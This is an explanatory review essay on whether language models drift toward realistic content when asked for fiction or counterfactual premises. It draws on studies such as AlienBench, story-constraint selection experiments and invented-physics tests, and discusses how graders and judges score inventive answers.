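# Do language models prefer the plausible when asked for fiction, and do graders penalise invention?

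## What makes fiction implausible, and when does a request allow it?

People ask large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for fiction as well as facts. A user may want a fairy tale, a science-fiction setting, or an account of what would have followed if Napoleon had won at Waterloo. Each request sets a *premise*, an invented or counterfactual condition, and allows the answer to depart from what is true in the real world. A departure that the request allows or demands is a *licensed departure*.

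A model may drift back toward realistic content even when the request allows or asks for something unrealistic. This tendency is a *plausibility preference*. The *grader*, the person or program that scores the answer, may also mark an inventive answer down because it departs from known facts. Researchers have directly measured what models write by default, but the evidence about graders comes mostly from factual question answering and general studies of creative writing.

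### How models learn and who grades them

Developers first train a language model, which is a neural network, to predict the next word in a vast amount of writing. The result is a *base model*. A good deal of that writing is fiction. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) cites a count in which about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in the training set of Meta's LLaMA model were works of fiction. What a model learns in training is its *parametric knowledge*, as opposed to the information in the prompt.

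*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. Developers typically train it first on example answers, then on preference judgments, in which people or other models pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. This changes which continuations the assistant tends to produce, so the tastes of the people who judge can affect everything it writes.

Collecting a human judgment for every answer would be slow, so developers often train a *reward model* to imitate those judgments. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. Usually, the difference between two answers' scores determines the estimated probability that a human judge would prefer the higher-scoring one. Post-training then pushes the assistant toward high-scoring answers.

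An *LLM judge* is simpler to set up because it is an ordinary language model, prompted in plain language to score or compare answers. Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025) used one in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, where they planted contradictions in old short stories. They showed GPT-4o the lines they had altered and kept a story only if at least four of five runs reported a contradiction. At least three people then checked each story, and 207 of about 300 remained, so the LLM judge had evidently accepted a fair number of contradictions that people did not.

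### Four properties that "realistic" runs together

Content is *factual* if it is true of the real world and *plausible* if it could happen there. It is *typical* if it is common in texts of its kind, and *coherent* if it agrees with its premise and with itself. Content often has some of these properties but not others. A dragon guarding gold is typical of fairy tales and coherent, but implausible. Jane Austen's Emma Woodhouse is plausible but never existed. The wave of molasses that killed 21 people in Boston in 1919 is factual but not typical of any kind of text. In a story without magic, a detective who dines in London and in Paris at the same hour is incoherent, even though either dinner alone would be plausible.

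Researchers often measure how typical a text is by the probability that a language model gives it. This is convenient, but it doesn't measure whether the events could happen. Dragons don't exist, for example, but a dragon guarding gold is very predictable in a story.

Audience research supports keeping the properties apart. *Perceived Realism*, a study of persuasive stories on three topics, found that plausibility, typicality, factuality and narrative consistency are separate dimensions of how real a story seems. Plausibility predicted how emotionally involved people became but not how far they identified with the characters, while typicality predicted identification but not emotional involvement. These results may not fully apply to fantasy, since the stories were meant to persuade. In *Cultivation and the Perceived Realism of Stories*, Busselle and Bilandzic (2012) discuss fantasy and argue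 that audiences change their standard with the genre. Some viewers object when a cowboy's six-shooter never runs out of bullets, but not when a Storm Trooper's blaster fires forever. They add that audiences still expect basic logic and recognisable human behaviour in even the strangest settings.

"Implausible" also needs subdividing. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) call an event *improbable* if it is possible but uncommon in our world, such as chilling a drink with snow. An *impossible* event, such as chilling a drink with fire, breaks a law of nature but might happen in a world with other laws. An *inconceivable* event, such as chilling a drink with yesterday, makes no sense in any world because its description contains a conceptual mistake. They also found that language models represent these differences internally.

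Most people can roughly draw these lines. In *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025), 149 people sorted 70 such events into the categories, with "nonsense" as the label for inconceivable events. Participants agreed with the researchers on 96% of the probable events, 83% of the inconceivable ones, 63% of the impossible ones and 55% of the improbable ones. Some of the disagreement is understandable, since one of the "improbable" events was baking a cake in an air fryer. When 50 people rated how likely the events were, from 0 to 100, the impossible ones averaged 5.0 and the inconceivable ones 4.2, with no reliable difference between them. People must therefore use some judgment other than likelihood to tell a wild but workable premise from gibberish.

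### A town where water flows uphill

Suppose a user writes: "Write a story set in a town where water flows uphill." The premise is impossible but easy to picture and to reason about. Here are four answers a model might give:

- **Answer A** works out the consequences. Rain lands in the valley and runs up the streets to a lake on the summit. The rich, who built on the hilltop for the view, now spend their money on flood walls.
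- **Answer B** explains the water away. A visiting surveyor discovers that the slope is an optical illusion, and that the streams run down like any others.
- **Answer C** accepts the premise and then forgets it. The streams climb on the first page, but on the third a child drops a toy boat in the river and watches it float down to the sea.
- **Answer D** tells the same story as A, then adds a note to the user saying that the town really exists and giving its location.

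Only A shows full *imaginative compliance*, which means keeping the premise and working out what follows from it.

B shows a plausibility preference because the user asked for a town where water flows uphill and got one where it doesn't. The story is coherent and might even be good, and it could happen, since there are real "gravity hills" where water seems to run the wrong way. A single answer like this proves little, because a human author might choose the same twist on purpose. The preference is a tendency that only shows up across many answers.

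C is incoherent because a toy boat drifts down to the sea in a town where water runs uphill. This is a *continuity error*, which Sclar and colleagues define as a statement in a story whose opposite follows from everything else that is true in the story. Lists of plot holes often include "impossible events" as a separate kind, but Sclar and colleagues treat these as contradictions of the story's own setting. On that view, the error is the ordinary river, since the story's setting allows streams to run uphill. We can't tell from the text alone whether the model lost track of the premise or its parametric knowledge of rivers overrode it.

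D contains *fabrication*, meaning invented content that the request does not allow. Many researchers call this hallucination. The user's request allowed an invented town, but not a false report about the real world.

The meaning of "hallucination" depends on which world an answer is checked against. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) describe a model that receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries would call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies factual questions would call it true. Liu and colleagues propose specifying three things before judging an answer: a reference world that settles what is true, the part of that world the model can see, and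 a policy for conflicts between sources. An answer contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false on those terms.

For the uphill story, the sensible reference world is the invented town, and the policy should let the premise override parametric knowledge. The note in answer D makes a claim about real geography, so its reference world should be the real one. One answer may therefore need two checks. The definition is also broader than fabrication as used here. It would blur differences that matter for this subject by counting B and C as hallucinating too, since "the slope is an illusion" and "the boat floated down to the sea" are both false of the invented town.

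It also matters whether the false claim is inside the fiction. If the narrator of answer A swears that the town is real, that is part of the story. The philosopher David Lewis held that a storyteller pretends to tell the truth about things he knows, and the pretence deceives nobody. The note in answer D is outside the fiction. A human parallel is Janet Cooke's "Jimmy's World", a largely made-up story that the Washington Post ran as reporting in 1980. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) recounts that it won Cooke a Pulitzer Prize, which she later returned.

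### How much of the real world a story keeps

Answer A is still realistic in most respects. Its townspeople have two legs and their bread goes stale, though the text mentions neither. Nobody would call this realism a failure of imagination, and a well-developed theory explains why not.

Lewis's *Truth in fiction* (1978) gives the classic account of what is true in a story. Lewis considers the possible worlds in which someone tells the story as known fact. On his first analysis, a statement is true in the story if, among those worlds, some where it holds are closer to ours than any where it fails. The Sherlock Holmes stories never mention his liver, but a world where he lacked one would differ from ours in a way the stories don't require. So in the stories he has a liver, though whether it is average-sized stays open.

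This analysis carries too many real-world facts into the story. In "The Speckled Band", Holmes concludes that a snake reached its victim by way of a rope, and many readers take the snake for a Russell's viper. But as Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) points out, that viper is not a constrictor and could not have climbed a rope. If real zoology applies in the story, Holmes got it wrong, and hardly anyone reads it that way. Lewis's second analysis therefore measures closeness from the world as the author's community openly believed it to be. This allows Holmes to be right, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes an awkward result. God would exist in every Victorian novel that takes no stance on the matter, because Victorian England was openly religious.

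Readers also use other stories as background. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, imagines a dragon called Scrulch, whose own tale may say little about fire. Scrulch breathes fire anyway, because readers combine the tale with what they have learned about dragons from other stories. Since dragons don't exist, readers fill in such details from what is typical of the genre.

The literary theorist Marie-Laure Ryan turned Lewis's idea into a rule about reading, the *principle of minimal departure*. Under this rule, readers assume that the story's world matches the real one wherever the story does not contradict it. Ryan's *Possible Worlds and Cognition* gives the example of Kafka's Gregor Samsa, who wakes up as an insect. Readers imagine Gregor with six legs because insects have six, and they don't conclude that insects in general can talk.

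Critics have objected that minimal departure pulls every fictional world back toward realism, and some have proposed a principle of *maximal* departure for fantastic works. Ryan replies, rightly I think, that maximal departure gives the imagination nothing to work with, since the thing maximally different from an insect could be a cow, a rainbow or the square root of −1. The critic Richard Walsh also objects that minimal departure clutters a story with irrelevant facts. Ryan answers that the rule mostly works by exclusion. It rules out a Charles Bovary with one leg, but readers are free to ignore his legs altogether and to give Emma Bovary either blue eyes or brown.

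Minimal departure is a rule only for filling in what the premise leaves open, so it compares only worlds in which the premise holds. That excludes the town in answer B, where the uphill flow is an optical illusion. Answer B may look like minimal departure because its town is much closer to our world than a town with climbing streams, but it is closer only because it drops the premise.

Rewarding departures from reality for their own sake would be just as mistaken. The standard definition of *creativity* has two parts, novelty and value. Kim and Runco, in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, call them originality and effectiveness, and note that the definition is widely accepted but hard to turn into a scoring rule. A page of random words would be novel but have no value. If the people in the uphill town also had nine legs and spoke backwards, the story would depart further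 from reality than answer A does, but it would not meet the user's request any better.

So counting realistic details cannot reveal a plausibility preference. A test has to check whether the realism replaced something the user requested. The stale bread in answer A fits the request, but the surveyor's discovery in answer B removes its whole premise. A preference is harder to detect when a request allows invention without demanding it, such as "write a story about a town". A realistic story and a story about streams that flow uphill are both good answers to that request. No single answer can be wrong for being realistic, so a preference could appear only in how often a model picks the ordinary town.

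## Do models stay close to the real world when free to invent?

People who are free to invent often stay close to what they know. For *Structured Imagination* (1994), the psychologist Thomas Ward asked people to imagine and describe a creature from another planet. According to *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026), most of the creatures had features typical of Earth animals, such as matching left and right sides, legs and a central nervous system, although the task didn't require them to resemble anything on Earth. This was true of professional science-fiction writers as well as college students.

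Ward attributed this to prior knowledge. Someone inventing an animal thinks of animals they have already seen and reuses their features. Raters found descriptions more original when people began with an abstract idea rather than a particular animal.

Young children also lean toward realism. For *Young Children Are Reality-Prone When Thinking about Stories* (2013), Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked preschoolers to choose what should happen next in a story. The children tended to choose realistic events, even when the story had begun with fantastical ones. This is closer to the uphill town than Ward's task is, because the children returned to realism after the story had already departed from it.

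A language model that gives its alien four legs and a pair of eyes may just be doing what a person would do. To learn about models, researchers need to know how often models do this, and whether they still do it when the request forbids it.

### Ten models describe an alien

Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen adapted Ward's task to test ten language models. Five were proprietary (including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra) and five had weights that anyone can download (including Mistral Large 4 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). Each model wrote 30 separate descriptions for each of six prompts, for a total of 1,800.

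The plain prompt was "Imagine a creature that lives on an alien planet. Describe it in detail." In another, the creature had to be as different as possible from any on Earth. Three specified a harsh environment, and the last required a fuller description, including any biology that would help someone understand the organism.

Three LLM judges (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) then scored each description on ten features: symmetry, sense organs, locomotion, body plan, body covering, reproduction, metabolism, communication, habitat and cognition. A feature scored 1 if it differed in kind from what is typical of Earth animals, and 0 otherwise. For locomotion, six legs scored 0 because the creature still walks, while rolling scored 1. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen added up the ten scores and averaged the totals over the three judges. The judges' totals agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's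 alpha of 0.913, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Two of the descriptions illustrate the scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 2.67 for inventing the "lanternback", a grazing animal the size of a small horse, with six jointed legs and a row of glass plates along its spine that light up when it runs. Ministral 3, a small model from the French company Mistral, scored 6.00 for inventing the "Veyth'zun", a jelly-like flier that lives in floating crystal caverns and has a glowing core for a brain. Most of the lanternback's strangeness is in details that the score doesn't measure.

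Averaging the ten models' scores for each prompt gives the following picture:

| What the prompt asked for | Average of ten models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A creature on an alien planet (plain prompt) | 4.1 | 2.16 (GPT-6 Luna) | 6.88 (Ministral 3) |
| A creature as different from Earth's as possible | 9.3 | 8.68 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 9.87 (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) |
| A creature on a planet with no light | 4.0 | 2.37 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 7.11 (Ministral 3) |
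| A creature on a planet with ten times Earth's gravity | 2.2 | 0.34 (GPT-6 Luna) | 4.18 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| A creature on a planet with oceans of liquid ammonia | 5.2 | 3.67 (GPT-6 Luna) | 5.94 (Grok 4.7) |
| A creature described in full detail | 5.1 | 2.16 (GPT-6 Luna) | 7.27 (Ministral 3) |

Under the plain prompt, the average alien departed from Earth's animals on about four features out of ten. On the other six, either it matched them or the description did not mention the feature. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen also gave the plain prompt to 100 people recruited online, who averaged 1.93, lower than any of the models. Models show the effect that Ward found in people, but on these figures they show less of it.

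The score measures how far a creature departs from a typical Earth animal, not how implausible it is. Squid move by jet propulsion, starfish have radial symmetry and hydras reproduce by budding, yet all three traits count as departures. A description of a real jellyfish would score several points. The score bears on plausibility only because a writer who sticks to what is typical of Earth will usually describe something that could exist there.

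### Inclination and ability

Models that write Earth-like aliens by default can invent stranger ones when asked. Every model scored at least 8.68 when the prompt asked for maximum difference. GPT-6 Luna rose from 2.16, the lowest score under the plain prompt, to 8.82, so one sentence of instruction was enough to override its default.

The gap between the highest and lowest models also shrank, from 4.7 points under the plain prompt to 1.2 points when they were told to differ from Earth. Ministral 3 scored highest under the plain prompt but second-lowest when told to differ, so a model's score under the plain prompt is a poor guide to what it can do on request.

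This ability is narrow, though. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen point out that a high score does not mean that a description is coherent or well written. A model could get full marks by listing ten exotic traits that no single organism could combine. The test shows that models can abandon Earth's biology when told to, but not whether they can work out a different biology in its place.

The plain prompt allows a strange creature but doesn't require one. When the prompt explicitly asked for maximum difference, the models complied almost completely. AlienBench therefore gives evidence that models tend toward the familiar when the request is open, but almost no evidence that this tendency is strong enough to override an explicit request for difference.

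Even in open requests, how closely models stay to the real world depends heavily on wording. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen tried five rewordings of the plain prompt, none of which explicitly asked for difference. All ten models scored higher with the one that began "Picture an organism that lives on a planet other than Earth", and their average rose from 4.1 to about 6.5. Several words changed at once, so the cause is uncertain, but "organism" is a likely one. "Creature" suggests an animal, while "organism" also covers plants, fungi and microbes, few of which have heads or legs. This fits Ward's finding about people who started from an abstract idea.

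For this reason, no single number can describe how far models stray from Earth by default. A model's average score typically differed by about 1.2 points between two wordings. The models' ranking also changed, although models that scored high with one wording still tended to score high with another. Each model wrote only ten descriptions per rewording, so some of this variation may be chance.

### Why high gravity produced such ordinary aliens

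The models scored lowest on one of the more exotic prompts, a planet with ten times Earth's gravity. They averaged 2.2, about half their average under the plain prompt. GPT-6 Luna averaged 0.34, so most of its creatures had no departures. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen report the drop but do not explain it.

The models may have been reasoning sensibly about physics. An animal on such a planet would weigh ten times what it weighs here, which makes tall bodies, thin limbs and flight much harder to sustain. A squat animal that crawls on many thick legs is a reasonable response. It would still score 0 for locomotion, because it walks, and 0 for symmetry if its legs are in matching pairs. Thick, armour-like skin would also still be classed as skin.

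If this explanation is right, some of the lowest scores in the study went to answers that fully followed the request to invent, like answer A with its flood walls in the uphill town. An answer describing a gas-filled creature that drifts regardless of the gravity would have scored higher, even though it followed the request less well.

The models may instead have reproduced a stock idea from science fiction, the squat, heavily built native of a high-gravity planet, without doing any physics. A prompt about gravity may also have led them to write at length about bones and muscles and leave out reproduction or communication, which would score 0 if missing. The physics can't have forced every model toward Earth's animals, since Gemini 3.8 Flash scored higher under high gravity (4.18) than under the plain prompt (3.20). Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen have published all the descriptions, so someone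 could check how often the creatures' bodies suit their planet.

Of the other two environments, ammonia oceans raised the average to 5.2. An ammonia sea counts as an ordinary watery habitat under the judges' instructions, so the increase must have come from other features of the creatures. Total darkness surprisingly made no detectable difference. A creature in the dark has an obvious need for unusual senses, but the models gave their creatures unusual senses very often anyway. Across the six prompts combined, between 74% and 97% of each model's descriptions had a departure in sense organs, so there was little room for darkness to add more.

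### How far the comparison with people can go

It would be easy to conclude from the scores that language models are more imaginative than people. There are several reasons not to.

Length is probably the most important factor. A feature that a description never mentions scores 0, as if the creature had the Earth version, so longer descriptions, which mention more features, have more chances to score. Ministral 3, which had the highest overall score, wrote an average of 1,916 tokens (words or pieces of words) per description. Grok 4.7 wrote about half as much and had the highest overall score of the proprietary models. The people only had to write 100 words. Few of them described an unusual way of reproducing (6%), communicating (7%) or thinking (5%), but they may not have thought to cover these things in such a short description.

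The prompt for full detail doesn't ask for anything strange, but it raised the models' average by about one point over the plain prompt, which gives a rough idea of how much the amount of detail affects the score. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen accept this effect as part of the test because how much to write is part of how people and models respond to a request. That is fair when comparing finished texts. To measure a preference, it would be better to count only the features that a description mentions, so that leaving out a creature's reproduction is not scored as choosing the Earth version.

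The people also worked under different conditions. They were crowd workers, paid to do small online tasks, so they had a financial reason to finish quickly. Their instructions, unlike the models' prompts, prohibited describing a creature from a book, film or game. Some workers may also have used AI. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen removed two responses whose formatting suggested this, but they could not detect subtler cases, and they do not regard the comparison as a final human baseline.

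Finally, a model may score well by reusing aliens from its training data, which very likely includes decades of science fiction and perhaps Ward's task itself. The score doesn't measure whether a creature is new or copied from that data. The two sample descriptions come from different companies' models, but both creatures glow, and both live in the twilight zone of a planet that always keeps the same face to its sun. Two examples prove nothing, but they illustrate how an alien can be unlike any Earth animal and still be typical of aliens in fiction.

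### Choosing the ingredients of a story

In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) studied how models choose among the elements of a story. They wrote 200 short constraints that a story could follow, 50 each for events, style, characters and setting. One setting constraint places the story in the kitchen or bedroom of a lived-in home, and another places it on an alien world with its own natural laws.

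Jung and colleagues tested six models: GPT-4.1, GPT-5, o4-mini, and one model each from the Claude, Gemini and Qwen families. In the main version of the experiment, each model was shown all 200 constraints in random order, without category labels, and had to pick exactly 20, justify each choice and discuss how well the constraints fitted together. The researchers ran this 160 times for each model under each of three instructions: one neutral, one stressing quality and one stressing creativity. This produced 2,880 sets of choices.

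The title refers to their main finding, which is that models chose style constraints about 78% more often than event constraints. The results for setting say more about realism. Jung and colleagues compared how often models chose each kind of setting with how often they would be expected to, given what was on the list. A ratio of 1 means that models chose it as often as expected:

| Kind of setting | Observed-to-expected ratio |
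|---|---|
| Cities and other built-up places | 3.66 |
| The connected present, with digital work and networked lives | 2.74 |
| Dreamlike or surreal rooms | 2.52 |
| A time in which past, present and future arrive out of order | 1.85 |
| Mythic or enchanted structures | 0.33 |
| The age of origins, when writing and early institutions took shape | 0.17 |

A model that picked 20 of the 200 constraints at random would include any given constraint in one set out of ten. A ratio of 3.66 would mean the constraint appeared in more than one set out of three, and a ratio of 0.17 would mean it appeared in about one out of sixty.

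A preference for the plausible would explain why the models favoured cities and smartphones over enchanted castles. It would not explain why they also favoured surreal rooms and scrambled time, which are impossible, or why they avoided the age of origins, a real period of human history that Jung and colleagues themselves label as realistic. The models seem to have avoided the remote past and the world of myth, but accepted the impossible when it took the form of a dream or a broken timeline. They may have been choosing what is typical of contemporary literary fiction, but this is only a guess, because the study did not compare their choices with published stories.

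The ratios also combine results from all three instructions, including one to favour the experimental. Some of the choices behind the 2.52 for surreal rooms came from models given that instruction, while the city's ratio is high despite those runs.

As with the aliens, the models' default choices were realistic but became less so when the instruction asked for something else. Under the neutral and quality instructions, models leaned toward cities, homes, transport hubs and the connected present. Under the creativity instruction, they moved away from all four and toward settings that included surreal and extraterrestrial ones. They also chose setting constraints 36% more often than under the neutral instruction, event constraints 19% less often and character constraints 29% less often.

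Jung and colleagues argue that the models treated surface strangeness as a sign of creativity, putting the story in an odd place instead of inventing an unusual plot or unusual people. This criticism has some force, because a town where water flows uphill is only a backdrop until it affects the characters' lives. But the models never wrote the stories, and a choice of 20 constraints can't show whether a model would have developed its strange setting well.

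Selecting differs from writing in other ways too. A list shows a model unusual options, including some it might never have come up with on its own. Ward's task is difficult because nobody supplies the alternatives. The choices also depend on one another, because a model that has to explain how its constraints fit together has a reason to add the connected present once it has picked a city. And a model may not write as its choices suggest. Jung and colleagues call selection a proxy, and they cite other research in which models' stated preferences differed from their actual behaviour.

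They did test whether ability could explain the choices, at least for style. GPT-4.1 picked 20 constraints again, once for how much they would contribute to a good story and once for how easy they would be to follow. It chose style constraints 11% less often when picking for ease, so ease alone doesn't explain its preference for them. Nobody has run the same check on realistic and unrealistic settings, so models might still choose cities partly because they are easier to write about. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may choose differently.

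### Evidence from finished stories

Two studies from 2026 looked at stories written by models. Both found large differences from human fiction, but few of those differences involve realism.

Rohrbacher, Nieth and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds*, gave GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Mistral 3.2 and Gemma 3 the genre and first sentences of older novels and tales, and had them continue the stories. Each model wrote 1,000 stories in English and 1,000 in German. A trained classifier sorted every sentence by how it presented space. Its categories included sentences in which characters move through a place and use the things in it, and sentences in which the place mainly creates a mood through the senses.

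The models wrote far more moody sentences than the human authors did. In the first 15 sentences of the English stories, these made up about 47% of GPT-4.1's sentences and 19% of the human authors'. In one pair, both stories open with the same sentence, in which a young woman enters a shabby room. The human author, writing in 1914, then has her put a five-dollar bill on the table and talk about Paris, while GPT-4.1 describes a stuffy smell of dust and distant rain.

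Both of those rooms could exist. The classifier records how a story presents a place, not whether the place could exist, so a kitchen can have as much atmosphere as a haunted castle. The result therefore isn't evidence for or against a preference for the plausible. The human-written English texts also date from 1800 to 1920, so some of the gap may reflect how fiction has changed since then.

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) used more recent human fiction and newer models. For each of 10,272 published short stories, a model wrote a prompt summarising the story's characters and situation. Five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5) then wrote their own stories from the same prompts. An LLM labelled every story on 304 features, such as how often the narrative jumps through time or whether the narrator explains the theme.

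The human stories were tied more closely to the real world in one respect. About 47% of them referred to other works by name, compared with 24% of the models' stories. The models generally used vague allusions and avoided naming real brands, places or works. Evidently, a model can favour realistic events and still avoid mentioning real things. Fiction often seems real because of its particulars, such as the name of a song on the radio rather than "an old tune".

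The models' plots were also tidier than life usually is. Around 79% of their stories had no subplots, compared with 57% of the human ones, and their events followed more closely from one another. The narrator explained the theme in 77% of the models' stories and 52% of the human ones. These traits are hard to call realistic, though they don't make the events less possible.

Russell and colleagues did establish that the models' stories are more typical than human ones. They measured how rare each story was by its distance from the most similar stories in the collection. On average, a human story was rarer than 71% of the stories, while a model's story was rarer than 49%. Among the six stories written from each prompt, the human one was the rarest 58% of the time, compared with 17% expected by chance. Typicality here covers the whole construction of a story, so it can't be used to judge how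 realistic the events are.

The study's design allows little direct testing of plausibility. Each prompt described the situation of a human story, and the collection included science fiction and fantasy as well as realistic fiction, so the prompt largely determined how strange the world should be. A model could still have made the story more realistic by explaining the magic away, but none of the roughly 30 features that best distinguished human stories from the models' stories measures whether the events could happen.

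Dream sequences could be an exception, since dreams let impossible things into a story, but the body of *StoryScope* does not support the claim that GPT overuses them. Its only result about dreams is that Claude tends to avoid them, and GPT's most distinctive habit is using gossip and rumour to move the plot. Russell and colleagues made the claim in the version of the abstract that the press picked up, and 404 Media repeated it in *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*.

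Even a solid finding about dreams would be hard to interpret. A dream can bring something impossible into an otherwise ordinary story, or it can explain the impossible away, as when a character wakes up and a river that flowed uphill turns out never to have existed. Russell and colleagues measured whether dreams or visions distort the story's sense of time, which does not distinguish between these uses.

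## Can models keep to a premise they know to be false?

The prompts in AlienBench left models free to describe a fairly ordinary animal. A request for a story about a town where water flows uphill gives them less freedom, because it states the unreal condition outright. A model can still fail in three ways. It can *reject* the premise, for instance by replying that water doesn't flow uphill. It can *explain the premise away*, as answer B did with its optical illusion. Or it can accept the premise and later *revert* to real-world facts, as answer C did when the toy boat floated down to the sea.

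Rejection is usually obvious from the first line, but a reversion may take up only one sentence far into a long story. This is partly why most experiments use questions instead of stories, since the answer to a question with a false premise can be easy to check.

### George Washington lives in India

The simplest test states something false and then asks the model to repeat it. Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 14 open-weight models in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*. One prompt stated as fact that George Washington lives in India, told the model to answer from that fact, and asked which country he lives in. The answer is in the prompt, so no reasoning is needed. Llama-3-70B nevertheless replied, "I apologize, but the fact provided is incorrect," and said that Washington had lived in the United States.

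Aggarwal and colleagues ran the test in 13 languages. Models made more errors of this kind in English, French, Swahili and Turkish, where they had also recalled real facts well. The researchers think there is a trade-off, with a strong memory for facts making it harder to follow a context that contradicts them. That may be right, but languages differ in many other ways, and these four all use the Latin alphabet. A more direct test would compare, within one language, facts that a model knows well with facts it barely knows.

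The prompt also called the false statement a "fact" and never mentioned fiction. Someone who told a chatbot in earnest that Washington lives in India would probably want to be corrected. The experiment shows that models sometimes reject a premise they were told to use, but they might do so less often when the user asks for a story.

Some of the rejected premises were plausible but not typical. Given the premise that Li Wei lives in Russia and Sergey lives in China, Mistral-7B rejected the part about Li Wei because the name is Chinese, although plenty of people with Chinese names live in Russia.

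### A false premise that depends on true facts

Stories require more than repeating the premise, because the writer has to combine it with things that are still true. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, illustrate this with a question that moves Paris to Italy and asks which country the Eiffel Tower is then in. Answering it takes three steps:

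1. Accept that Paris is in Italy, and set aside the stored fact that it is in France.
2. Recall that the Eiffel Tower stands in Paris, which the question doesn't mention.
3. Combine the two and answer "Italy".

Stored knowledge can interfere with the first step if the model keeps treating Paris as French. It can also lead the model to skip Paris altogether, because the training data links the Eiffel Tower directly to France. The premise doesn't mention the tower, so the model must recall the tower's location before it can tell that the premise matters. The model can't ignore all stored knowledge, because the second step depends on it. Similarly, a writer describing the uphill town has to give up one fact about rivers and keep almost everything else about rain, boats and mills.

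The Paris question was only an illustration. In their actual tests, Yamin and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 (Thinking) yes-or-no questions about causes, where guessing would score 50%. Each prompt stated that one event causes another and then asked about a further effect:

| What the premise did | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated something true | Excessive rain causes flooding. Does it cause infrastructure damage? | 90–100% |
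| Added something new | Excessive rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60–75% |
| Contradicted something true | Excessive rain makes deserts expand. Does it promote cactus growth? | Near 50% |

When the premise contradicted a fact the models had stored, their answers switched between the two. Training GPT-4o further on 160 examples barely helped.

Some of these errors may be reasonable answers to poor questions. The expected answer about cacti is "yes" because cacti grow in deserts, but a desert that spreads because of heavy rain is presumably wet, and cacti do badly in wet soil. The premise therefore undermines the fact that the model is supposed to keep. Even the Paris question has this problem, because an Italian Paris might never have built the tower.

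Models can also apply a premise too widely. Yamin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an artificial network of facts, then trained them further on questions with false premises. The models soon learned to repeat whatever the premise mentioned, and they never did well on questions where the premise was irrelevant. This is like saying that if New York were in Canada, the Eiffel Tower would be too. When the researchers mixed false premises into the training from the start, accuracy approached 100% on both relevant and irrelevant premises, so this kind of network can learn the task.

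### Longer answers from newer models

More recent models do well on short questions with false premises. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on IfQA, an established set of such questions. All six scored between about 90% and 93%. These scores are far above the near-chance results for GPT-5, but the questions were different, and IfQA dates from 2023, so the models may have seen it in training.

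The same six models had more trouble with 220 open questions that required a long explanation. The researchers collected these from sites such as Worldbuilding Stack Exchange and AlternateHistory. A typical premise is that smartphones were never widely adopted. An LLM judge checked whether each answer supported the causal links it claimed and whether it met a list of question-specific requirements, including keeping to the premise. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 64.6 out of 100, and the lowest, GLM-5.1, scored 52.0. These scores are not percentages of correct answers, since the questions have no single correct answer.

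Wang and colleagues then checked the answers that scored below 60 for "premise drift", or departures from the premise. They found it in 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak answers, 30.3% of Claude Opus 4.7's, and between 35% and 39% of the other four models'. They give no figure for all answers. Missing or unsupported causal steps were more common than drift for every model, appearing in 49% to 70% of weak answers.

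An answer can drift from its premise without drifting toward the real world. Physics problems make the direction of drift easier to check, because real physics predicts a specific number. Dong Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, described events in invented worlds to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models had to infer each world's laws and then predict what would happen in new situations.

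In one world, force produces speed instead of acceleration, so a pushed block moves at full speed immediately and stops when the push ends. None of the models' 45 numerical predictions there had the right direction of change but an amount taken from real physics. In another, "Decay World", every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second. All 60 predictions had the right direction, but 23 had the wrong amount because the models used real physical relations. Most often, they applied the decay to energy and calculated everything else from it.

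For example, if the swing of a weight on a spring shrinks by 1% per second, a 10 cm swing becomes about 3.7 cm after 100 seconds. If the energy shrank by 1% per second instead, the swing would still be about 6 cm, because the energy depends on the square of the swing. Both answers describe a world that is running down, but only one follows the law in the premise.

Decay World is the clearest evidence here of reversion to real-world facts, though it comes from only five runs per model. The models also failed to infer the law fully in 8 of the 15 runs, so some of the apparent reversion may be a failure to learn the premise in the first place. A user who asks for a story normally states the premise, which should make it easier to keep. If the pattern carries over to fiction, a model might write that every stream flows uphill but still give the town drains and water mills that only work if water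 flows downhill.

Models can also understand an invented rule and still fail to act on it. In *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026), Donghua Zhang gave models puzzles in which they could travel back in time and change anything except what they had already read in a record. In one puzzle, a dance troupe needs a golden dragon head that may have been left behind. The model can go back and put it on the van, unless it has already looked at a photo showing the head still in the hall. Looking at the photo cuts the chance of success from 100% to 30%.

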